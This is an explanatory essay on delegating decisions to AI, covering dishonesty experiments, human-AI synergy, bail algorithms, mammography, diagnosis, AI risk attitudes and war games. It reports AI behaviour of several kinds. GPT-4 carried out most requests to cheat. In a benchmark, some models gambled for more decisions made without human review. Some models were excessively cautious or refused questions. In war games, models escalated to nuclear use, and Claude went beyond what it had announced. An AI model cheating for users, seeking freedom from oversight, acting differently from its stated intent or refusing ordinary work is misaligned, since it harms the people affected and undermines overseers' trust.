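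Some people delegate because they can't bear to choose. Kunreuther and colleagues considered this a potentially harmful response to life-and-death decisions, and a machine makes it easier because it is always available and never refuses out of pity. But the painful part is often the trade-off between things the chooser values. If Ms Jones asks a machine to pick her treatment without saying how she feels about an early death, it has to use someone else's values. Heckerman would not let Pathfinder do this. She could reasonably answer the adviser's questions first and then let the machine choose the treatment. That might also spare her some guilt, though the evidence that people feel better when someone else decides comes from decisions made by other people, not machines.

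### Delegation and dishonesty

Delegating can also make it easier to do wrong. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report ten private die rolls and paid them one cent for each point reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways.

| How people reported the rolls | Honest participants |
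|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By giving the machine an exact rule for each roll | About 75% |
| By choosing examples for it to learn from | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

This is probably because a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without spelling it out. The results were similar in a second experiment, where people could choose whether to delegate and about half did. However, the study counted any dial setting short of full accuracy as at least partly dishonest, and some people may have picked a middle setting without intending to cheat. People could earn at most 60 cents from the rolls.

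*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that about a quarter of people asked for some cheating when they wrote instructions in ordinary language. There was no clear sign that they asked machines for more cheating than they asked of other people, but GPT-4 was more likely to comply. It carried out 93% of requests to cheat as much as possible, compared with 42% for human agents. In a game about paying tax, the figures were 61% and 26%. The human agents had a financial incentive to comply, so many gave up money to stay honest. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often.

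Delegation can also make people more generous. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where group members must each give up some money to avoid a shared loss. But it cites another experiment in which people who could choose a human agent to divide money for them tended to pick whoever gave away the least. The effect probably depends on whether a person gains by cooperating or by cheating, and on how openly she has to state what she wants.

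The wording of an instruction therefore matters even to someone who doesn't want to cheat. If the homeowner tells an AI agent only to find the cheapest flood insurance, it might leave a past flood off the application, and the insurer could later refuse to pay for a new one. She should tell it to answer every question truthfully and show her the form before sending it. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, explicitly forbidding cheating in the particular task worked better than general appeals to behave ethically, but it did not always work.

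## Testing the person, the machine and the two together

The calculations for the clinic assumed that the machine's probabilities were accurate and that the doctor's mistakes were independent of the machine's. Either assumption could be wrong, so the clinic should measure how the doctor and the machine perform before delegating anything.

### Three arrangements, one set of cases

A full test compares three arrangements: the doctor decides alone, the machine decides alone, and the doctor decides with the machine's advice. Researchers need to give all three the same cases or divide the cases among them at random. Otherwise one arrangement may look better only because its patients were easier to diagnose.

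Researchers call it augmentation when a person with a machine does better than the person alone, and synergy when the pair does better than either alone. A clinic that will always leave the decision to a doctor only needs to know whether there is augmentation. A clinic that might let the machine decide also needs to know whether adding the doctor improves on the machine alone by enough to justify her time.

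The test should score mistakes by the harm they do. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and missing a case is again 100 times as harmful as treating someone needlessly. A test might produce these results:

| Arrangement | Missed cases | Needless treatments | Correct decisions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 20 | 500 | 94.8% | 2,500 |
| Machine alone | 10 | 900 | 90.9% | 1,900 |
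| Doctor with machine | 18 | 300 | 96.8% | 2,100 |

The machine alone does the least harm because it misses fewer sick patients, and counting the doctor's time would increase this advantage. The pair makes the fewest mistakes, however, so a researcher who counted only correct decisions would report synergy.

### How well anyone could have done

If a person and a machine do badly together, comparing their result with how each does alone doesn't show whether the information was poor or the person used it poorly. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the two by calculating how well a perfectly rational person would have done with the same information.

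Suppose a doctor and a machine judge the same 100 scans. Both are right on 60 and both are wrong on 10. They disagree on the other 30, of which the machine gets 20 right and the doctor 10. The machine therefore scores 80 and the doctor 70. Guo and colleagues call the higher score, 80, the rational baseline, because anyone could reach it by always trusting the better source.

Now suppose that 12 of the 30 disputed scans are blurred, and the doctor is right about 8 of those. The machine is right about 16 of the 18 clear ones. The best policy is to trust the doctor on blurred scans and the machine on clear ones. It scores 60 + 8 + 16 = 84, which is the rational benchmark. Someone who always knew which of them was right would score 90, but it would be unfair to expect that of a real doctor.

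Two doctors can fall short of 84 for different reasons. The first follows the machine on 18 disputed scans, the right number, but picks them at random. She averages 76, losing all 8 points because she fails to tell when the machine is right. The second follows it on all the clear scans and half the blurred ones. She averages 82, losing 2 points because she relies on the machine too much. Advice to trust the machine less would help the second doctor but not the first.

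Guo and colleagues applied this method to earlier experiments. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI system. The pairs did better than either people or the system alone, though still far below the benchmark. Participants accepted the advice too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Accepting it on the wrong questions reduced their performance much more. In another, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI system was so much better at this than people that even perfect use of both judgments would barely have improved on the system alone, so the experiment had almost no chance of finding synergy.

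The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, because a rule fitted to past cases can perform better on them than it will on new ones. Guo and colleagues repeated their calculations with similar cases grouped, which reduces this problem, and reached the same conclusions.

A benchmark is also fair only if participants had enough information to reach it. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, imagine a study in which people use a model that predicts delays to decide whether to book flights. The participants know how accurate the model is overall, but not how often flights are late. They can't work out the chance of a delay from accuracy alone, so the study's researchers can't call their choices biased.

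Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of decisions made with AI. In 39 of them, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information to find the best choice in at least one version of the experiment. Many published claims that people trust AI too much or too little are therefore weaker than they appear.

When a study does supply the information, researchers can look for the step where people go wrong. The homeowner beside the Brown River could start with the wrong base rate, misread the engineer's survey, or change her estimate by the wrong amount after reading it. She could also reach the right probability and still choose an option that doesn't fit it. A clearer report would help only if she had misread the survey.

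### Formulas against clinicians

Psychologists first compared people with formulas, without testing the two together. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas. A 2000 review of 136 such studies by William Grove and colleagues, which Kahneman and Klein cite, found that the formula usually did at least as well as the clinician.

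Meehl also described an exception. A formula might predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg can make a better prediction. Clinicians who can overrule a formula should beat it if they reliably notice such cases, but they will make its predictions worse if they often see exceptions where there are none. To find out which happens, researchers have to test clinicians who use a formula, as well as comparing clinicians with formulas.

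### Outcomes that nobody sees

Much of the later evidence comes from American bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant can go free before trial and on what conditions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) considered these hearings a good test of machine learning because judges make millions of such decisions a year, and each depends on predicting what the defendant would do if released.

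But researchers learn what defendants do only if judges release them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that past bail decisions hide the outcomes that a risk score is meant to predict. If a judge jails a man whom the machine would have recommended releasing, nobody finds out which of them was right. Medicine has the same problem when doctors order biopsies only for patients who look ill.

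One response is to assume that a jailed defendant would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that this assumption can be badly wrong, because judges probably use information that the records omit. For example, a judge may release one of two men with identical records and jail the other because he threatened a witness in court. Judged by the records alone, the jailed man would look as safe as the released one. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) observes that every method of filling in the missing outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

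Kleinberg's group reduced the problem by using differences between judges. Suppose courts assign cases more or less at random, and a lenient judge releases 90 defendants in 100 while a strict one releases 80. The researchers know how all 90 defendants released by the lenient judge behaved. They can let an algorithm choose 10 of those 90 to jail, then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 the strict judge released. In their simulations, the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime.

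The comparison works because the algorithm jails only people whom a judge released. The comparison can't show what would happen if the algorithm released someone whom every judge would jail. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) similarly objects that standard corrections for missing outcomes assume every kind of case has some chance of having its outcome observed. The simulations also treated the algorithm's choices as final, but judges in real courts can usually overrule them.

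### When judges can overrule a score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large American city where judges saw a risk score but often overrode its recommendation. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that leniency would not be mistaken for a lack of skill. To estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, they extrapolated from differences among judges who were assigned similar defendants almost at random.

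Overriding the algorithm raised the rate of misconduct before trial by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The more accurate judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the less accurate judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. A court that wants to keep human review could therefore measure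 how accurate each judge's overrides are, instead of giving every judge the same freedom to override.

Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports a much lower figure from New York City. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges there make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This doesn't contradict the 90%, because it is a minimum and concerns a different city and a different kind of mistake.

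The machine's results were less favourable in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data. The judge chose between cash bail and release on a promise to return. In about half the cases, chosen at random, the judge also saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history.

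Randomising the advice solves part of the problem of missing outcomes. Suppose that without advice a judge releases 700 of 1,000 people, and 560 of those released behave well. With advice, the judge releases 720 of another 1,000, and 580 of those released behave well. Nobody knows how many people in each group would have behaved well if the judge had released everyone, but random assignment should make that number, *N*, about the same in both. The judge therefore set needless bail for *N* − 560 people without the advice and *N* − 580 with it, so the advice spared about 20 people needless bail, whatever *N* is.

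In the trial, the recommendation made little difference. The judge disagreed with it in about 30% of cases without seeing it and in about 25% after seeing it. The judge's error rate did not change significantly.

The trial had no cases in which the score decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results the score could have produced. The main uncertainty came from people the score would have released but the judge did not. They made up about 9% of the cases the judge decided without advice. The researchers could still show that following the score would have led to more needless bail. Llama 3, an older language model they tested on the same facts, was also harsher than the judge.

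The results differ partly because the score was stricter than the judge. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge set it in about 25%. A stricter rule will impose more needless bail even if it ranks defendants well. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the release rate fixed, so their results and the Wisconsin results can both be right.

The comparison also depends on how bad each kind of error is. For violent crime, the judge was clearly better than the score if imposing bail needlessly was at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who then committed a violent offence. Many people would put that ratio far lower, and we can't tell from the data which was better at those lower ratios. The score was not clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

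Judges may also have aims that a risk score doesn't measure. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges who received risk scores for sentencing departed from the recommendations systematically, in ways that suggested they had other goals. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. A judge who is lenient with a young offender because prison might ruin his life will look like a poor predictor, but she may be deliberately weighing that harm against the risk that he reoffends.

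Public pressure doesn't seem to make judges use the scores better. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They soon went back to following them about as often as before, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

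### Hundreds of experiments with generative AI

Bail scores are simple formulas, and people now work with far more capable systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined experiments on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Their October 2026 analysis covers 1,955 results from 420 papers.

They measured each result with Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a slight correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points. This lets researchers combine experiments that used different scales.

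| Comparison | Results | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 1,955 | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| People with AI against the better of people alone and AI alone | 171 | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

People did clearly better with AI than without it (augmentation). If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.53 means that the average person with AI would beat about 70% of people working alone. But on average the pairs did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, so there was no synergy. Letting the better one work alone would usually have produced a better result.

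The same researchers found this pattern in 2024 in 370 results that mostly involved older kinds of AI. Augmentation was 0.64 and synergy −0.23. The new analysis uses almost entirely different studies, which makes the pattern more convincing. The confidence interval for the new synergy figure includes the old one, so the new analysis doesn't show that synergy has become harder to achieve.

AI helped people most when it was better than they were at the task. This was more common when people were making a decision than when they were creating something. Augmentation and synergy were both greater when people and AI divided the work. Augmentation was also greater when the AI explained its output, and smaller among crowdworkers, who do short tasks online for pay.

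These comparisons can't show what caused the differences. Experiments that divided the work may also have used different tasks or more skilled people, and Vaccaro and colleagues didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made. A clinic should treat dividing the work as an idea worth testing.

Results also varied widely around the averages. About 93% of this variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance, so some pairs probably did achieve synergy. The synergy figure comes from only 54 experiments, which may not resemble the rest, and the figure shrank to −0.20 when the researchers removed 8 outliers. Smaller experiments reported larger benefits from AI, which may be a sign of publication bias, as in the research on nudges.

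Comparing the pair with whichever of its members scored higher biases the result slightly against the pair. If the person and the machine are equally good, chance will make one of them score higher, and the pair then has to beat that score. With 50 independent scores in each group, this would lower *g* by about 0.08 on average, which is too little to explain the *g* of −0.35.

AI agents found the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers. A second AI system, from a different developer, agreed with 90% of the initial screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made after reading the papers. It found no wrong numbers in a sample of 30 papers. But the human checks were small, and the two systems might make some of the same errors. A larger limitation for high-stakes decisions is that the analysis combines gains in speed, accuracy and creativity, and doesn't weigh mistakes by the harm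 they do.

### When a pair can beat both of its members

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out exactly when synergy is possible. Suppose a doctor first answers alone, then sees the machine's answer and makes a final decision. If they agree, she keeps the shared answer, so the pair can gain or lose only when they disagree:

- gain over the machine = share of cases where she rightly overrules it − share where she wrongly overrules it
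- gain over the doctor = share of cases where she rightly accepts its correction − share where she wrongly accepts it

Synergy requires the person to be right more often than wrong, both when she overrules the machine and when she gives way to it. High accuracy isn't enough if the person and the machine make the same mistakes.

If she sometimes abandons an answer that she and the machine agree on, both gains also include the mistakes she corrects this way, minus the correct answers she gives up. If some mistakes do more harm than others, she should weight each case by the harm a mistake would do.

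Campagner and colleagues tested these conditions on seven medical studies and found synergy in three. Two of the seven show how it can succeed or fail:

| | Knee scans | Videos of bowel lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor rightly overruled the machine | 202 | 954 |
| Doctor wrongly overruled the machine | 238 | 251 |
| Doctor rightly accepted a correction | 46 | 827 |
| Doctor wrongly accepted a correction | 21 | 540 |
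| Accuracy of doctor alone | 76% | 77% |
| Accuracy of machine alone | 80% | 73% |
| Accuracy of both together | 77% | 80% |

The radiologists reading knee scans did slightly better with the machine's help, but when they overruled it they were wrong more often than right, so together they did worse than the machine alone. The endoscopists were much better at recognising their machine's mistakes.

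In all four studies without synergy, the machine was more accurate than the doctors. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting it, but their counts suggest that the doctors corrected it too often. In each study, the doctors kept their own answer in most disagreements, and when they did, they were wrong more often than right.

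The studies have other limits. Some used simulated AI advice, and the largest gain, about 9 percentage points, came from a study with only 12 X-rays. The doctors also looked at each case twice, so a second look alone might explain some of the improvement.

Doctors would find it easier to choose when to overrule a machine if it gave them a useful measure of its confidence. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, show that a less accurate machine can help more if its confidence better shows when it might be wrong. For a person who is right 70% of the time, their formula gives a combined accuracy of 84% with a machine that is also right 70% of the time and is more confident in a correct answer than in a wrong one about 92% of the time. If the machine is right 80% of the time but is more confident in a correct answer than in a wrong one only about 64% of the time, the combined accuracy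 is 81%.

The formula assumes that the person uses the confidence scores perfectly. Li and Steyvers also ran an experiment in which 110 people judged which colour of dot was most common in a short animation. Participants did better when the machine's confidence more clearly distinguished its correct answers from its mistakes. A clinic choosing between two systems should therefore compare how well doctors perform with each, instead of just buying the more accurate one.

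### Mammograms in Sweden

A Swedish trial tested a way of dividing work between radiologists and AI in ordinary medical practice. Two radiologists usually read each mammogram in Sweden. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk scans.

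The software therefore provided advice to radiologists and determined how much human attention each scan received. Radiologists still decided which women to call back for more tests. Interim results showed a 44% reduction in the work of reading scans, according to a January 2026 report on the full results by the medical news site ecancer.

Researchers can't immediately tell whether a woman with a clear scan has cancer, because doctors don't biopsy women who look healthy. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (January 2026), Gommers and colleagues therefore waited to see who was diagnosed before the next screening. They reported that screening with AI had detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, with no increase in false alarms.

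Finding a larger share of cancers doesn't necessarily help patients, because some cancers grow too slowly to cause harm. Suppose standard screening finds 74 cancers and misses 26 that appear later, so it detects 74%. If AI finds the same 74 plus 20 harmless tumours, but misses the same 26, its detection rate is 94 out of 120, or 78%, yet no one is better off.

The number of cancers that appear between screenings is a better guide. It was 12% lower with AI, but chance could explain that. The trial gives good reason to think radiologists can do much less reading without making screening worse, but it doesn't yet show that AI saves lives. It also had no group in which the software decided alone, so it can't show whether the remaining radiologist improves on the software.

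### Simulated patients at Microsoft

Microsoft compared a different pair of arrangements, the machine alone and physicians alone. Its system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports the results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
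|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians were allowed to use reference materials on the hard cases. This format is more realistic than a multiple-choice exam because the system has to determine what information it needs. The gap is also far too large to dismiss, and it remained large on the more ordinary cases.

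Still, simulated cases leave out much of a doctor's work. In an earlier version of the test, which Nori and colleagues describe in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a language model with access to the case file answered the questions. If someone ordered a medical test that was not in the file, the model made up a plausible result. A real patient may forget a symptom, misunderstand a question or get worse while waiting for a test. Somebody also has to notice the faint rash or odd way of walking that a case file already describes.

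The hard cases are also unusual because medical journals choose patients with interesting diseases. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people with a certain kind of headache has a rare illness. A system that recognises 95% of those cases but wrongly diagnoses the illness in 2% of the other patients will raise about 21 false alarms for every real case it finds. Researchers can't measure this false alarm rate with a set of cases in which everyone has a serious disease. The physicians were also generalists, who would normally send such difficult patients to a specialist.

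The scores count correct diagnoses, not the harm from wrong ones or from unnecessary tests. They also don't measure how well physicians would do with MAI-DxO's help. If the pattern in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined holds here, physicians using it would score above 36% on the hard cases, but might well score below the 83% that the system achieved alone.

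## Setting the machine's attitude to risk

Someone has to choose a machine's attitude to risk, even if its forecasts are perfect. Suppose the homeowner's software correctly puts the chance of a flood at 1 in 100 and has the authority to renew her $2,500 policy. It will drop the policy if it maximises her average wealth, but renew it if it uses the logarithmic utility that fitted her own answers.

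### Whose attitude it should have

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) applies three views from the philosopher Johanna Thoma to AI agents. A machine might copy its user's attitude to risk. It might instead follow the same standard for every user, such as maximising expected value. Or its developer might be free to give it any reasonable attitude.

Copying the user's attitude to risk makes most sense when the machine represents her, for example by answering her email or arranging her meetings. Risk can also matter to her in itself. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious saver whose adviser stakes her pension on an extremely risky bet and wins. The bet did her no harm if she cares only about money, but it did if she also minds having her savings put at risk.

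A user may not have a single attitude to risk for the machine to copy. An investor may fear both losing money and having too little to retire on, and always picking the safer investment may leave her with too little. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite figures from the broker Charles Schwab for model portfolios between 1970 and 2014. A conservative portfolio would have turned $10,000 into about $390,000, with a worst loss of 14%. An aggressive one would have turned it into about $892,000, with a worst loss of 44%. Some attitudes to risk also endanger other people, as when a passenger wants her self-driving car to go 30 mph over the speed limit. A developer could therefore let the machine copy its user's attitude only within limits.

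The machine also has to find out its user's attitude to risk. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, asked GPT-4o and o1-mini to predict the lottery choices of people in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing from their age, gender, education, income and city. Both models predicted more caution than the people had shown. A machine that guesses from such facts may be more cautious than its user, so it should ask her.

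A common standard avoids this guesswork, and developers have a duty of care to the people who will bear the losses. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider it negligent to release an agent without testing how it handles risk, and reckless to release one known to take unreasonable risks. Lara Buchak goes further and argues that anyone choosing for a person whose attitude to risk is unknown should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. For example, a carpool driver needs her passengers' permission to drive them with broken seat belts, but not to arrive late because she was fixing the belts.

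Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this counts the harm of a loss but not of a missed gain. A saver also has a complaint if overly cautious software leaves her with half the pension she could have had. Giving losses priority already assumes risk aversion, so it can't justify it.

The practical case for maximising expected value is that many small gambles average out. Suppose a machine can accept an even chance of winning $1,000 or losing $750, which gains $125 on average. If it accepts once, its user has a 50% chance of losing money. If it accepts 100 independent gambles like this, she gains $12,500 on average and has only about a 7% chance of losing money overall. A machine that makes thousands of small choices would cost her a great deal by refusing every one that looked risky.

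A single large gamble has no later ones to offset it. Gambles also don't average out if they all depend on the same event, as a hundred bets on the Brown River would. And averaging helps only if the person who bears the losses also receives the gains. Suppose a company's software declines flood insurance for 10,000 homeowners on separate rivers, each facing our homeowner's odds and premium. Together they come out $5 million a year ahead on average, but about 100 households lose $200,000 each, and the others don't pay them back.

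Software that applied the homeowner's logarithmic utility to her total wealth would be almost risk-neutral for small sums and would still insure the house, so she doesn't need separate rules for small and large gambles. For a user who hasn't answered an analyst's questions, a moderately cautious default that she can adjust seems best.

### How nine models choose

AI models already have attitudes to risk, whether or not anyone chose them. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured these attitudes for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. They tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

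Each model chose between a sure amount and a gamble with an even chance of a high or a low payoff. The researchers varied the sure amount in small steps and repeated each question 50 times. The sure amount at which the model switched from the gamble is its certainty equivalent. The risk premium is how far this amount falls below the gamble's average payoff, as a percentage of that average. For example, a model that switches at $8.5 million when the gamble pays either $5 million or $15 million has a risk premium of 15%.

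In one test, the average payoff rose from $10 to $10 million. The low payoff was always half the average, and the high payoff was always one and a half times it. The last row of this table adds what the homeowner, with $300,000 and logarithmic utility, would do.

| Chooser | Risk premium at $10 | Risk premium at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
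| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |
| The homeowner | 0% | 13% |

Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a manager who tries out a model on a small sum may be surprised by what it does with a whole portfolio. They accept that greater caution at higher stakes may be desirable, and the last row supports this, since a perfectly consistent person would also become more cautious. Participants in Holt and Laury's experiments did so too. A premium of 5% or 10% on a gamble worth $10 is the odder result, because it is hard to reconcile with Rabin's argument about small gambles.

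Newer models were generally closer to risk-neutral. In a gamble that paid 20 tokens or nothing, the certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The sure amount rose one token at a time, so a risk-neutral model would switch from the gamble to the sure amount between 9 and 10. The researchers also compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families. The newer model chose the higher average payoff more often in every family except GLM.

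Older models could usually calculate the average payoff, but they often gave more weight to details of the situation. Newer models more often ignored those details. Among the GPT models' answers that followed the average payoff, the share that never discussed the situation rose from 35% to 93%. This evidence comes from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced their choices.

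Taking the same attitude to risk in every situation can be a mistake. In one scenario, the manager of a teachers' pension fund chose between a certain return of 5.5% a year and an even chance of 12% or 2%. In one answer, Opus 5 took the safe return because a shortfall would hurt teachers who had no time to plan again. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also cautious here, but they were close to neutral in most other scenarios. In a different scenario, an AI system could gamble on how many decisions it would make without human review. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the option with the higher average, although nobody had told them to seek independence. Opus 5 often declined the gamble, and it was strongly risk averse in 6 of the 13 scenarios.

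Opus 5 was also less predictable. In a test of repeated and reworded questions, the paper's table shows that its answers varied more than those of the three other models, although the text describes it as substantially more stable. When the researchers repeated identical questions, the standard deviation of its certainty equivalent was 0.31 tokens, compared with less than 0.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. Showing it the offers separately instead of together moved its certainty equivalent by about 1.5 tokens.

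Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. It declined the question about independence 89% of the time when the gamble came first, but only 1% when the sure option came first. So newer models are not all becoming neutral, and a company that updates its model can't assume the old results still hold.

### Choosing for a person

Five of the nine models were more cautious when the tokens were for a person than when they were for the model itself. The gamble was worth 10 tokens on average.

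| Model | Certainty equivalent for itself | Certainty equivalent for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 |

The other four were close to neutral in both cases. When the researchers made each token worth $10 to the person, Gemini 3.8 Flash became even more cautious, while GPT-5.6 Sol didn't change.

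The extra caution would be expensive, though it may look like a duty of care. Opus 5 would give up about $20 to avoid the risk in a gamble worth $100 on average, while the homeowner should give up only a few cents. An agent this cautious in every small purchase would waste her money protecting her from losses she could easily bear.

All of these gambles had even odds, and Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that models may treat small probabilities differently. A model could make the same choice as the homeowner on every gamble with even odds, yet treat a 1 in 100 chance of a flood as zero. The researchers also don't yet know whether a model's answers about lotteries predict what it does when it controls a real account.

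### From one task to another

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic tasks to compare 100 people with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Max. Each participant steered a simulated drone through wind and obstacles, judged how urgently patients needed care, and divided money among investments. Participants rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers graded their decisions from cautious to aggressive. Recording both the rating and the decision helps to distinguish a machine that misjudges a danger from one that recognises and accepts it.

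Five of the six models ranked in the same order of caution in all three tasks, but this result depends on leaving out Grok 4 after seeing its results. Grok 4 was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. With all six models included, the drone ranking agreed only weakly with the others. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume a model that invests cautiously will also be cautious with patients. The models also covered a narrower range of attitudes than the people did, so an unusually bold or cautious user may find no model that suits her.

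How a choice is described can matter as much as the task. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) looked for the pattern described by prospect theory, that people take more risk to avoid losses than to make gains. He tested GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. In every scenario, the models chose among half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point, and a 25% chance of two, all of which average half a point.

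| Scenario | Chose a risky option when facing losses | Chose a risky option when facing gains |
|---|---|---|
| Sports final | 92% | 11% |
| Naval crisis | 76% | 45% |
| Border dispute | 75% | 32% |
| Company merger | 34% | 38% |
| Trade dispute | 12% | 18% |
| Career change | 12% | 57% |

The models followed prospect theory in the first three scenarios and did the reverse when choosing a career. The sports final had by far the largest effect, although Payne emphasises the military scenarios. It's also a less clean test than the lung-cancer study, where both wordings gave the same facts. In the final, the team was level in one version and 15 points behind in the other, and a losing coach with two minutes left has good reason to gamble.

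When Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 similar choices as pure mathematics, they almost always rated the options equally good. When he required them to pick one, they chose the certain option every time, whether the payoffs were gains or avoided losses. A purely numerical test could therefore miss how a model behaves when the same odds appear in a story.

### Simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had copies of one model run eight nations in a war game lasting 14 simulated days. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. All five escalated early, and some runs became much more violent in a single day. In the scenario that began without a conflict, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5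 and Llama 2 Chat, and about 7% of the actions of the GPT-4 version without that training. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one.

These models are long out of date, and Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept whose results probably depend on the instructions. Later models were no more peaceful in a different simulation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

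Claude used battlefield nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation's random accidents made an already severe choice worse.

Someone who had watched GPT-5.2 or Claude only in calmer conditions would have misjudged how each behaved under pressure. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost all four against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six of eight. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but once a conflict became more serious, it went further than it had announced in well over half of its choices.

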